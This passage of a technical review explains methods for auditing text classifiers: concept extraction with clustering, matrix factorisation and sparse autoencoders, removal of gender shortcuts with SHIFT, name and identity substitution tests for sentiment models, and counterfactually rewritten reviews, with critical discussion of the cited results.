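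In that last layer, 95% of RoBERTa's clusters and 78% of BERT's contained almost only sentences with the same label. Fine-tuning is supposed to separate the labels, so this is weak evidence of which concepts the classifier uses. A cluster of sentences about Freeman could have equally uniform labels. Human annotators found that the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 of 50 cases, but ChatGPT's description helped in only 17. These judgements don't show that the classifier relies on what the sentences have in common.

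### Splitting a vector into parts

Clustering assigns each vector to exactly one cluster, so a sentence that complains about both the plot and the acting can't count as an example of both. Matrix factorisation removes this restriction by treating each vector as a mixture of concepts. COCKATIEL, a method that Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, collects excerpts from texts that the classifier gives one label. It stacks their last-layer activations as the rows of a matrix $A$ and searches for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

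$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^{\top}\|_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one excerpt contains. If "boring plot" is (2, 0, 1) and "bad acting" is (0, 1, 1), an excerpt with one unit of the first and two of the second has the activation (2, 2, 3). No number in $U$ or $W$ may be negative, so concepts add up and never cancel. The activations can't be negative either, so Jourdan and colleagues inserted a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros, into RoBERTa's classification layers. Someone auditing an existing classifier without such a layer would have to modify it first.

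The next step is to find out which concepts matter to the classifier. COCKATIEL multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random masks $M$, rebuilds the activations and computes the classifier's output $Y$ each time. It ranks concepts by their total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

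$M_i$ is the mask for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ denotes the other masks. The index is the share of the variation in the output that involves concept $i$. Suppose each mask is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If $Y = M_1M_2$, so that the output is nonzero only when both concepts are present, each index is 2/3. These indices add up to more than 1 because each counts the interaction in full, as occlusion does for words.

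This ranking comes from changing the concepts and observing the output, so unlike a LACOAT cluster, it is evidence of what the classifier relies on. On IMDb film reviews, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices lowered the classifier's score faster than removing them in random order. To see what a concept means, Jourdan and colleagues deleted words one at a time and measured how much of the concept remained. They named the top three concepts for negative reviews "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie".

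Jourdan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict only whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. In 994 beer reviews, people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste, and the researchers looked for the concept that best matched each aspect. With 20 concepts, the average F1 was 47.0, compared with 40.9 for the best competing method. F1 was 69.4 for appearance but only 32.4 for palate. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best-matching concepts on the same reviews they used for scoring. They acknowledge that a match doesn't show how much a concept matters to the prediction.

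### Thousands of features, a few at a time

Twenty concepts give only a coarse description of a classifier. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands, which researchers call features, but it allows only a few of them to be active at once. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. For each token, an encoder turns BERT's activation $h$, which has 768 numbers, into 6,144 feature values $z$. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

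$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each feature has a direction, which is one column of $W_{dec}$, and its value in $z$ is how much of that direction the decoder adds. In the original form of the method, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. If it were the only term, the autoencoder could copy 768 numbers perfectly using 768 meaningless features. The second term penalises every active feature, so training favours features that capture something many activations share. Kerrigan and colleagues limit the number of active features directly, by keeping the 8 largest feature values for each token and setting the other 6,136 to zero.

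To interpret a feature, people read the passages where its value is highest and look for a common theme. The news classifier had features for Nintendo consoles, for hostages and for the first number in a sports score. But names based on the strongest examples can be too narrow. One feature had its highest values on words like "weapons" in articles about nuclear weapons, but it also had lower values in articles about international conflict in general. Another, which seemed to represent the Space Shuttle, was also active on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

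### Ranking features by the errors they accompany

There are 6,144 features, too many for a developer to read examples of each, so Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that helps developers choose which ones to inspect. For each feature, the tool compares the classifier's labels with the correct ones on the articles where at least one token activates that feature. Developers can then rank the features by, for example, the percentage of these articles that the classifier labelled Business instead of the correct Sci/Tech.

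A high rank shows that a feature is correlated with errors, but Kerrigan and colleagues say it doesn't show that the feature causes them. Suppose a feature for Google is active in 50 articles, and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong. Articles about Google's share price are hard to sort because they concern both technology and business, so the classifier might make the same 20 mistakes without the feature. To test whether the classifier relies on the feature, a developer would have to set the feature to zero, rebuild the activation and let the classifier finish its computation.

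Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier with SAEfarer. They rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, but some had doubts about the features. Some features had no clear meaning, and others were hard to activate with test sentences that should have worked. One student expected the tool to be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The difficulty arose partly because SAEfarer showed only a few words around each active token. A feature's value can also depend on the rest of the article, so pasting the same few words into the test box didn't always reproduce it. Kerrigan and colleagues think that trying other SAE sizes, other sparsity limits and newer training methods would improve the features.

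### Tying features to the label

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, whether or not their contents affect the label. ClassifSAE, which Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, reserves a small group of features for information about the label. A simple classifier sees only those features and learns to predict the label that the language model itself gave, right or wrong. The training loss has three parts:

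$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{SAE} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{sparse}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{SAE}$ is the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ is the error of the simple classifier, and $\mathcal{L}_{sparse}$ penalises any feature that is active in more than 10% of a batch of texts. Le Bail and colleagues added the penalty because some features were active in a large share of the texts and nearly duplicated one another. The autoencoder takes one vector per text, such as the vector for the marker at the start, and needs only 10,000 to 100,000 texts.

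They tested seven language models on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. ClassifSAE's competitors were an ordinary sparse autoencoder and three other methods of finding concepts, each limited to 20 concepts. Here are the averages over the four tasks for the smallest and the largest model:

| Method | BERT: labels kept | BERT: labels flipped | BERT: texts where active | Llama 8B: labels kept | Llama 8B: labels flipped | Llama 8B: texts where active |
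|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 93.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 38% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 25% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 39% | 98.3% | 7.3% | 61% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 20% | 88.9% | 16.0% | 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 10% | 96.4% | 17.6% | 10% |

"Labels kept" is how often the model gives the same label when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. "Labels flipped" is how often removing a concept changes the label, among texts where that concept is active. HI-Concept has a clear lead for BERT, which is unsurprising because its training rewards concepts that affect the prediction.

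For Llama, ClassifSAE's 17.6% is barely above the ordinary autoencoder's 16.0%, but ClassifSAE's features are active in far fewer texts. Multiplying each percentage by the average share of texts in which a feature is active suggests that removing one ClassifSAE feature changes about 2% of all labels, compared with about 7% for an ordinary feature. ClassifSAE's main advantage is therefore that its features are more specific.

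Le Bail and colleagues measured how specific a feature is by encoding the sentences that activate it with a separate network, Sentence-BERT, and checking how similar the resulting vectors are. ClassifSAE scored highest for six of the seven models, and ConceptSHAP was slightly ahead for Llama. But this measure favours features that represent topics, because sentences about cybersecurity resemble one another more than sentences containing a negation do. A feature that accurately represents negation could still score low.

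### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features to repair a classifier. In their method, SHIFT, people inspect the features that a classifier relies on and remove those unrelated to the task. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies from the web. According to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the dataset's training set has 257,478 biographies from 28 occupations, with each person's gender inferred from pronouns.

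Marks and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to classify professions. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They first estimated how much each feature contributed to the correct label $y$ on the training texts. The effect of removing feature $f$ is

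$$m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. A positive effect means that removing the feature makes the correct label less likely. Integrated gradients provided an estimate for all features without a separate run for each. This left 67 important features. The researchers read the strongest examples of each and judged that 55 were irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set these to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

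| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer follows gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| After removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
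| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Answer follows gender" is how often the classifier answers "nurse" for a woman and "professor" for a man, which would be 50% if it ignored gender. The original classifier mostly detected gender. Removing features changed its answers, which is evidence that it relied on them. SAEfarer's rankings can't provide such evidence. Removing human-chosen features also worked at least as well as removing features chosen automatically using gender labels from the test data.

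Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for removing shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they chose gender as the shortcut and so knew what to look for. A feature for an unfamiliar shortcut, such as a phrase common on one university's web pages, would be easier to mistake for something relevant.

Later versions often leave out the human judges. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) removed between 1 and 200 of the features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced biographies, and also found that the classifier depended less on gender afterwards. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an automated version of SHIFT to measure autoencoder quality. Choosing features using gender labels loses SHIFT's main advantage, which is that it needs no labels for the shortcut.

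### What sparse autoencoders add to simpler methods

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared SHIFT with simpler methods on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. (Their SHIFT results for Pythia-70M are identical to the original ones, so they probably copied them.) One of the simpler methods, concept bottleneck probing, uses no autoencoder. It trains a probe whose only inputs are the similarities between a text's activation and the vectors for a fixed list of concepts.

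| Method | Gemma 2B: profession | Gemma 2B: worst group | Gemma 9B: profession | Gemma 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Probe on a few autoencoder features | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

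With Pythia, SHIFT with retraining reached 93.1% accuracy, against 83.3% for concept bottleneck probing. With Gemma 9B, its lead was only 1.3 points, and it did slightly worse on the worst group, so sparse autoencoders had little accuracy advantage on the largest model. However, with sparse autoencoders the researchers didn't have to list concepts in advance, which matters more when they are trying to discover a shortcut than when they already suspect gender.

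Removing features without retraining also worked less well than it had with Pythia. In Gemma 2B, the answer followed gender 51.6% of the time after removal, down from 79.5%, but profession accuracy rose by only 3 points. Retraining added another 21. The original classifier may have learned so little about professions that it had little else to use without gender. For an auditor, the drop to 51.6% is the important result because it shows what the original classifier relied on. The gain from retraining doesn't show this, since retraining produces a different model.

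Yin and colleagues also propose a faster method. They train a sparse linear classifier directly on the autoencoder's features, and a person removes the gender features that have large weights. With retraining, the method reached 96.9% on Gemma 9B in about two minutes of computing, compared with almost 18 minutes for SHIFT. But this method also builds a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one.

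The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how it was trained. Training starts from random numbers, and the objective doesn't single out one correct set of features, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different ones. The researcher also decides how many features there are and how many can be active at once. An auditor who finds a "Freeman" feature in one autoencoder should check whether a second one contains it too. The classifier may still rely on the name even if an autoencoder has no such feature. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in Pythia's activations, and a shortcut could be in that remainder.

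### Reading single neurons instead

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons, meaning individual numbers in an activation, seemed impossible to interpret. Many neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

If single neurons were readable, auditors could work with them directly and avoid the autoencoder's errors and arbitrary settings. The failed attempt to use neurons with SHIFT is evidence that they are not readable, but it is not strong evidence. Marks and colleagues counted every coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates with no nonlinear function before them, and these may be harder to read than the units inside a perceptron.

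Even if every neuron had one clear function, a concept could still be spread over hundreds of them. After Marks and colleagues removed the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, the classifier's predictions still matched gender 73.2% of the time. Repeating the experiment with only the perceptron's neurons, and having people choose which to remove, would show whether readable neurons are also enough to find and remove a shortcut.

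## Swapping names, identity terms and phrases in sentiment inputs

A substitution test can reveal a shortcut without access to a classifier's activations. The tester replaces a word that should not affect the label, such as Morgan Freeman's name in a film review, and measures how much the score changes.

A single sentence is weak evidence of how a classifier behaves, so testers usually fill the blanks in templates from lists of words. A template with one blank for a name and one for an adjective produces 400 sentences from 20 names and 20 adjectives. The tester needs only the classifier's scores, so the method also works on commercial services whose models are secret.

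### The three types of test in CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for this kind of testing. Users list the capabilities that a task requires, such as vocabulary or the handling of names, and write up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. "That cabin crew is extraordinary" should be positive.
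- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the prediction alone, such as replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a tweet about airport staff.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the score more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare two predictions by the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

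In November 2019 they tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. Some of the failure rates, now of historical interest, were:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label sentences with clearly positive or negative adjectives | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Replace a neutral word | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
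| Replace a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Replace a location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

Google's service failed 15.1% of the time when people's names were changed, slightly less often than the 16.2% for changes as trivial as "the" to "our". It therefore seems to have been unstable in general rather than reliant on names, and only the 20.8% failure rate for locations may reflect something more specific. The failure rate of a name test means little until the tester compares it with the rate for another harmless edit.

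Ribeiro and colleagues also tried sentences such as "I am a black woman." The commercial services always labeled them neutral. BERT always gave a negative label if the identity term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and a positive one if it was "Asian" or "straight". BERT's training data had no neutral label, which explains why it didn't label these sentences neutral, but not why its label depended on the identity term.

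Using these tests, Microsoft's team found previously unknown bugs in its own service after a session of about five hours, although the service had already been tested extensively. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), which uses language models to help write the test sentences, found that classifiers with over 90% accuracy on film-review sentences still failed consistently on negation.

### Shifts that cancel out

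As with averaged word scores, the mean of many shifts can hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose two classifiers score six sentences about "my son", and the tester then changes "son" to "daughter":

| Classifier | Change in each score | Mean change | Mean size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20, −0.20, +0.15, −0.15, +0.01, −0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | +0.01, +0.02, +0.03, +0.02, +0.01, +0.03 | +0.02 | 0.02 |

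A paired t-test checks whether the mean change differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The mean change is significant for B ($t \approx 5.5$) but not for A, even though the swap changes A's scores six times as much as B's. This is because B slightly favours daughters in every sentence, while A favours daughters in some sentences and sons in others.

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 sentences generated from eleven templates such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The person is either one of a pair such as "my sister" and "my brother" or has a first name associated with African Americans or European Americans. Fifty teams in a competition on emotion in tweets ran their systems on these sentences without knowing their purpose, which produced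 219 sets of predictions. Each system predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, either how positive a text was or how strongly it expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness.

Of the 36 systems that predicted positivity, 22 gave significantly higher scores to sentences about women, 9 to sentences about men, and 5 showed no significant difference. For race, 29 of the 36 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names and 4 to sentences with African American names. The average differences were small (at most 0.03 among the systems with a significant difference), but the largest single shift was 0.34.

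The anger predictions show the same contrast as classifiers A and B. In the 12 systems where a t-test found no significant gender difference, changing a man to a woman raised the score by an average of 0.042 when it rose and lowered it by an average of 0.043 when it fell. In the 21 systems that gave women significantly higher scores, the average changes were less than half as large, with a rise of 0.019 and a fall of 0.014.

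Kiritchenko and Mohammad also report each system's spread, the difference between its highest and lowest shift. It reached 0.57 for gender but only 0.15 for race. These figures aren't comparable, because most of the gender comparisons were between two single phrases, whereas the race test averaged the scores for 20 names on each side before subtracting, which hides the effect of any single name.

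A baseline system that learned only from the words in the competition's labelled tweets had a race spread of less than 0.002. The larger race effects in other systems therefore probably came from elsewhere, such as word vectors trained on general text.

*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) tested four small open-weight language models on the corpus. All four gave slightly higher emotion scores to sentences about women. The effects of race differed between models. One gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names, and another gave marginally higher scores to those with African American names.

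Such results also depend on the wording of the templates. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) trained a RoBERTa model on data from the same competition and reworded seven of the templates in 40 ways. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". The conclusion about gender bias changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. Twelve of these changes were only between significant and not significant, and one was a reversal of direction. Men got significantly higher scores in 28 of the 40 rewordings, so the overall direction was fairly stable for this model, even though a single template is unreliable.

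Names are also imperfect stand-ins for groups. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys this problem. People named "Latisha" and "Amanda" may differ in typical age as well as race, and one name may appear more often in training text. If swapping the names changes the prediction, the model responds to the name, but the swap doesn't show why.

### Swaps in real comments

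Templates are short and repetitive, so Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, put names into real text. They took 1,000 online comments containing words such as "he" or "she" from each of four collections, and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. They measured the spread for a set of names $N$ as

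$$\text{ScoreDev} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{SD}_{n \in N}\, f(x_n)\big]$$

where $f(x_n)$ is the score of comment $x$ with name $n$ in it. The formula takes the standard deviation across names within each comment, then averages over comments. For a sentiment model with scores from −1 to +1, it was between 0.07 and 0.08. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring name in a comment averaged 0.36 to 0.42. In a simple illustration, "I hate Katy Perry" scored −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" scored −0.60.

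The standard deviation better shows how much a typical name changes the score, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows as the tester adds names, even if most of them have little effect. Prabhakaran and colleagues chose controversial people because a model was more likely to have learned associations with them, so ordinary names might change the scores less.

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) used the same approach with 56 phrases, most of which mention a disability. They replaced pronouns in 1,000 Reddit sentences with these phrases and recorded the average change in the score from Google's sentiment service, again on a scale from −1 to +1. They used US guidelines to separate recommended phrases, such as "a deaf person", from discouraged ones.

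| Subject of the phrase | Recommended phrases | Discouraged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Mobility | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Mental health | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Hearing | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| No disability | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| All phrases | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The recommended phrase for someone with no disability, "a person without a disability", lowered the score by 0.05, slightly more than the average recommended phrase did. Some of the drop may therefore come from replacing a pronoun with a long phrase, or from the word "disability" itself, so "a person" would have been a cleaner comparison. Compared with the 0.05 drop, the shifts for Down's syndrome and mobility still look substantial, but the shift for hearing does not.

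The −0.27 comes from a single phrase, "an invalid", which the service may have treated as the adjective meaning "not valid". For Down's syndrome, the respectful phrase lowered the score far more than an offensive one, so the service was evidently not detecting the writer's attitude.

### Company names in financial text

Investors use sentiment scores to process more news and earnings reports than they could read. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, tested whether a company's name affects these scores. They had seven language models rate descriptions of company performance from Japanese earnings reports, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. Their counts give these results for the six models with about 10,000 valid pairs of ratings each:

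| Model | Name raised the rating | Name lowered the rating | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | +0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | +0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | +0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | −0.14 |

GPT-3.5's mean change is almost zero, yet a third of its ratings changed. Random variation in the model's answers could also produce this pattern. Running the nameless prompt twice would show how many ratings change when the prompt stays the same. Claude 3 Haiku's changes go too often in one direction to be due to chance, but the two prompts also differed slightly in wording. A placebo such as "Company A" would separate the effect of that wording from the effect of a real name.

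The companies GPT-3.5 marked up were smaller on average than those it marked down, which is one sign that something other than chance was involved. Nakagawa and colleagues describe this as a bias against small companies, but their figures suggest the opposite. GPT-4o tended to favour larger companies.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested 16 open-weight models, including Qwen3, with the names of 1,200 companies as well as politicians and countries. They used about 1,000 templates for each of several tasks, such as judging sentiment or financial risk. For each template, they converted a company's score $s$ to

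$$\delta = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all companies in that template. Averaged over templates and tasks, Google got +0.82, Microsoft +0.69 and PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, −0.59. Western companies averaged +0.045 and companies from the Global South −0.023.

Dividing by $\sigma$ makes it impossible to tell how far a name moves the original score. If the average score is 0.800 and $\sigma$ is 0.001, then +0.82 means a score of 0.80082, a difference that would hardly ever matter. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, it means 0.882. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, because their bias scores had an average magnitude of 0.105, compared with 0.076 for smaller models. But each model's bias scores are relative to its own $\sigma$, so the comparison shows that names shift the output of larger models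 more consistently from template to template. It doesn't show that names have a bigger effect on larger models.

Counting changed labels avoids this problem. In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) altered words for gender, race and bodily characteristics in 16,969 financial sentences, producing about 125,000 pairs. Changing one attribute changed the sentiment label in 0.58% of pairs for FinBERT, a small classifier, and in 3.99% and 6.05% for FinMA and FinGPT, two language models with 7 billion parameters. Two other classifiers, based on DeBERTa and DistilRoBERTa, have identical rates in every category. Different networks are very unlikely to match exactly by chance, so those figures may contain an error.

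### When the swapped word should matter

Some of the swaps that Hadj Kacem and colleagues made also change the meaning. One replaces "CEO" with "Assistant". A CEO's resignation matters much more to investors than an assistant's, so a classifier may be right to change its label.

Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with names, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. It gives the example of "black power" and "white power" and predicts similar cases in sentiment classification. By contrast, "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Rihanna" should get similar scores, because the writer's attitude is clear whoever the singer is.

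A company's name can carry information that a reader needs. "Fuel prices rose 10% this quarter" is good news in an oil producer's report and bad news in an airline's. So some of the rating changes that Nakagawa and colleagues call bias could reflect better readings of the text.

If the names helped the models recognise good news, companies whose ratings went up might later outperform those whose ratings went down. Nakagawa and colleagues compared the two groups' stock returns, adjusted for general market movements, over four periods of up to 60 trading days. Three of the 28 comparisons across seven models were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. The test is not decisive, since share prices may already reflect the information the model drew from the name.

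A model may also have learned from its training data what happened to a company after the report. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) addresses this by removing company names from headlines before scoring them. This prevents some uses of hindsight but also removes the information that distinguishes the airline from the oil producer.

Elbouanani and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by writing templates in which the text alone determines the label. Because the resulting sentences are artificial, the researchers compared companies' scores from the templates with those from 383 samples of real financial text. In English, the correlation was 0.94 for one 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 0.80 for another. They had rewritten the real sentences where necessary to remove identifying details, so the check supports using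 templates to rank companies more than it supports using them to predict results on unedited news.

A failed template test shows that a deployed classifier relies on a word in some sentences. To estimate how often this affects users, a developer can take a random sample of the texts the classifier receives in use, swap the names and count how many labels change. The developer can then do the same with another harmless edit for comparison. If none of 1,000 labels changes, the true rate of label changes for those swaps is probably below 0.3%.

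How much a shift matters also depends on how people use the scores. A shift of 0.03 would change about 3% of labels if scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and fewer if most scores were far from the cut-off. But an investor might ignore the labels and average the scores of thousands of articles about one company. Shifts like classifier A's would then largely cancel out, while a small, consistent shift like classifier B's would remain in full.

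## Measuring a concept's effect with rewritten reviews

A restaurant review can complain about the service without using the word "service", as in "our waiter forgot the starters, then argued about the bill". Replacing one word wouldn't turn that into praise, and deleting the sentence would remove the topic instead of changing the opinion, so someone has to rewrite it. The rewritten review is called a counterfactual text. It changes one concept and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. Comparing a classifier's outputs on the two versions shows how much the concept affects them.

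### The mean change across pairs

Suppose a classifier predicts a rating from 1 to 5 stars, and an editor rewrites three reviews so that the bad service in each becomes good:

| Review | Rating with bad service | Rating with good service | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent food | 3.1 | 4.3 | +1.2 |
| Average food | 2.2 | 3.4 | +1.2 |
| Cold, tasteless food | 1.4 | 1.7 | +0.3 |

The mean change, +0.9 stars, is the causal effect of the concept on the classifier's output. For $n$ pairs it is

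$$\text{effect}(c \to c') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[F(x_k^{c'}) - F(x_k^{c})\big]$$

where $x_k^{c}$ is review $k$ with the concept at its old value $c$, and $x_k^{c'}$ is the same review with the new value $c'$.

Each rewritten pair changes the comments on the service while keeping those on the food the same. Comparing ordinary reviews that praise the service with ordinary reviews that criticise it would take less work, but restaurants with good waiters often have good cooks too. If the classifier gave the two groups 4.4 and 2.1 stars on average, the food would probably account for much of the 2.3-star difference.

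The mean change can still misrepresent the effect on a particular review. Describing better service in the review that mentions cold food raised its predicted rating by only 0.3, so an explanation of that prediction should use this change rather than the mean.

### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to edit about 2,400 IMDb film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label fit. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some changed a rating from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. Others added sarcasm, or said that a fantastic setting was only "supposed" to be fantastic.

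The researchers trained classifiers on originals, on rewrites or on both, then tested them on 488 originals and the matching 488 rewrites. Their results for BERT and for a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for every word, were:

| Training reviews | Linear: originals | Linear: rewrites | BERT: originals | BERT: rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
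| 1,700 rewrites | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The linear classifier trained on the original reviews did no better than chance on the rewritten ones. One reason is that it had learned shortcuts, such as treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Editors had no reason to change those words, so a negative review of a horror film still contains "horror" after being rewritten as positive. When the training data include both versions, the word appears equally often with each label, and its weight shrinks.

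Shortcuts may explain only part of the drop. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the linear classifier on originals without the passages that editors changed, it labelled 57.8% of complete originals correctly, so the untouched text predicted the label only weakly. A linear classifier adds up word weights, so it would also have trouble with sarcasm and phrases like "only slightly more intriguing", even if its weights were sound. BERT scored 49.2% after the same cut, which suggests that it learned little from the untouched text that helped predict the label. When trained on complete originals, BERT lost only about 5 points on the rewrites.

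BERT trained on both original and rewritten reviews scored 88.5% on originals, slightly below the 90.2% scored by a BERT trained on the same number of reviews without rewrites. It scored 9 points higher than that model on rewrites. Part of that gain may come from learning how paid editors write, since another BERT model correctly distinguished rewrites from originals 77.3% of the time. Tests on other kinds of text avoid this problem because they contain no rewrites. In these tests, adding rewrites to the training data raised BERT's accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with training on an equal number of originals.

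### Why the gains are limited

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) showed how rewriting can also teach a model to ignore relevant features. If editors reverse the sentiment of film reviews only by changing what they say about the acting, the words "gripping plot" will appear in both a positive original and its negative rewrite, just as "horror" does. A model trained on both reviews will learn to ignore both terms.

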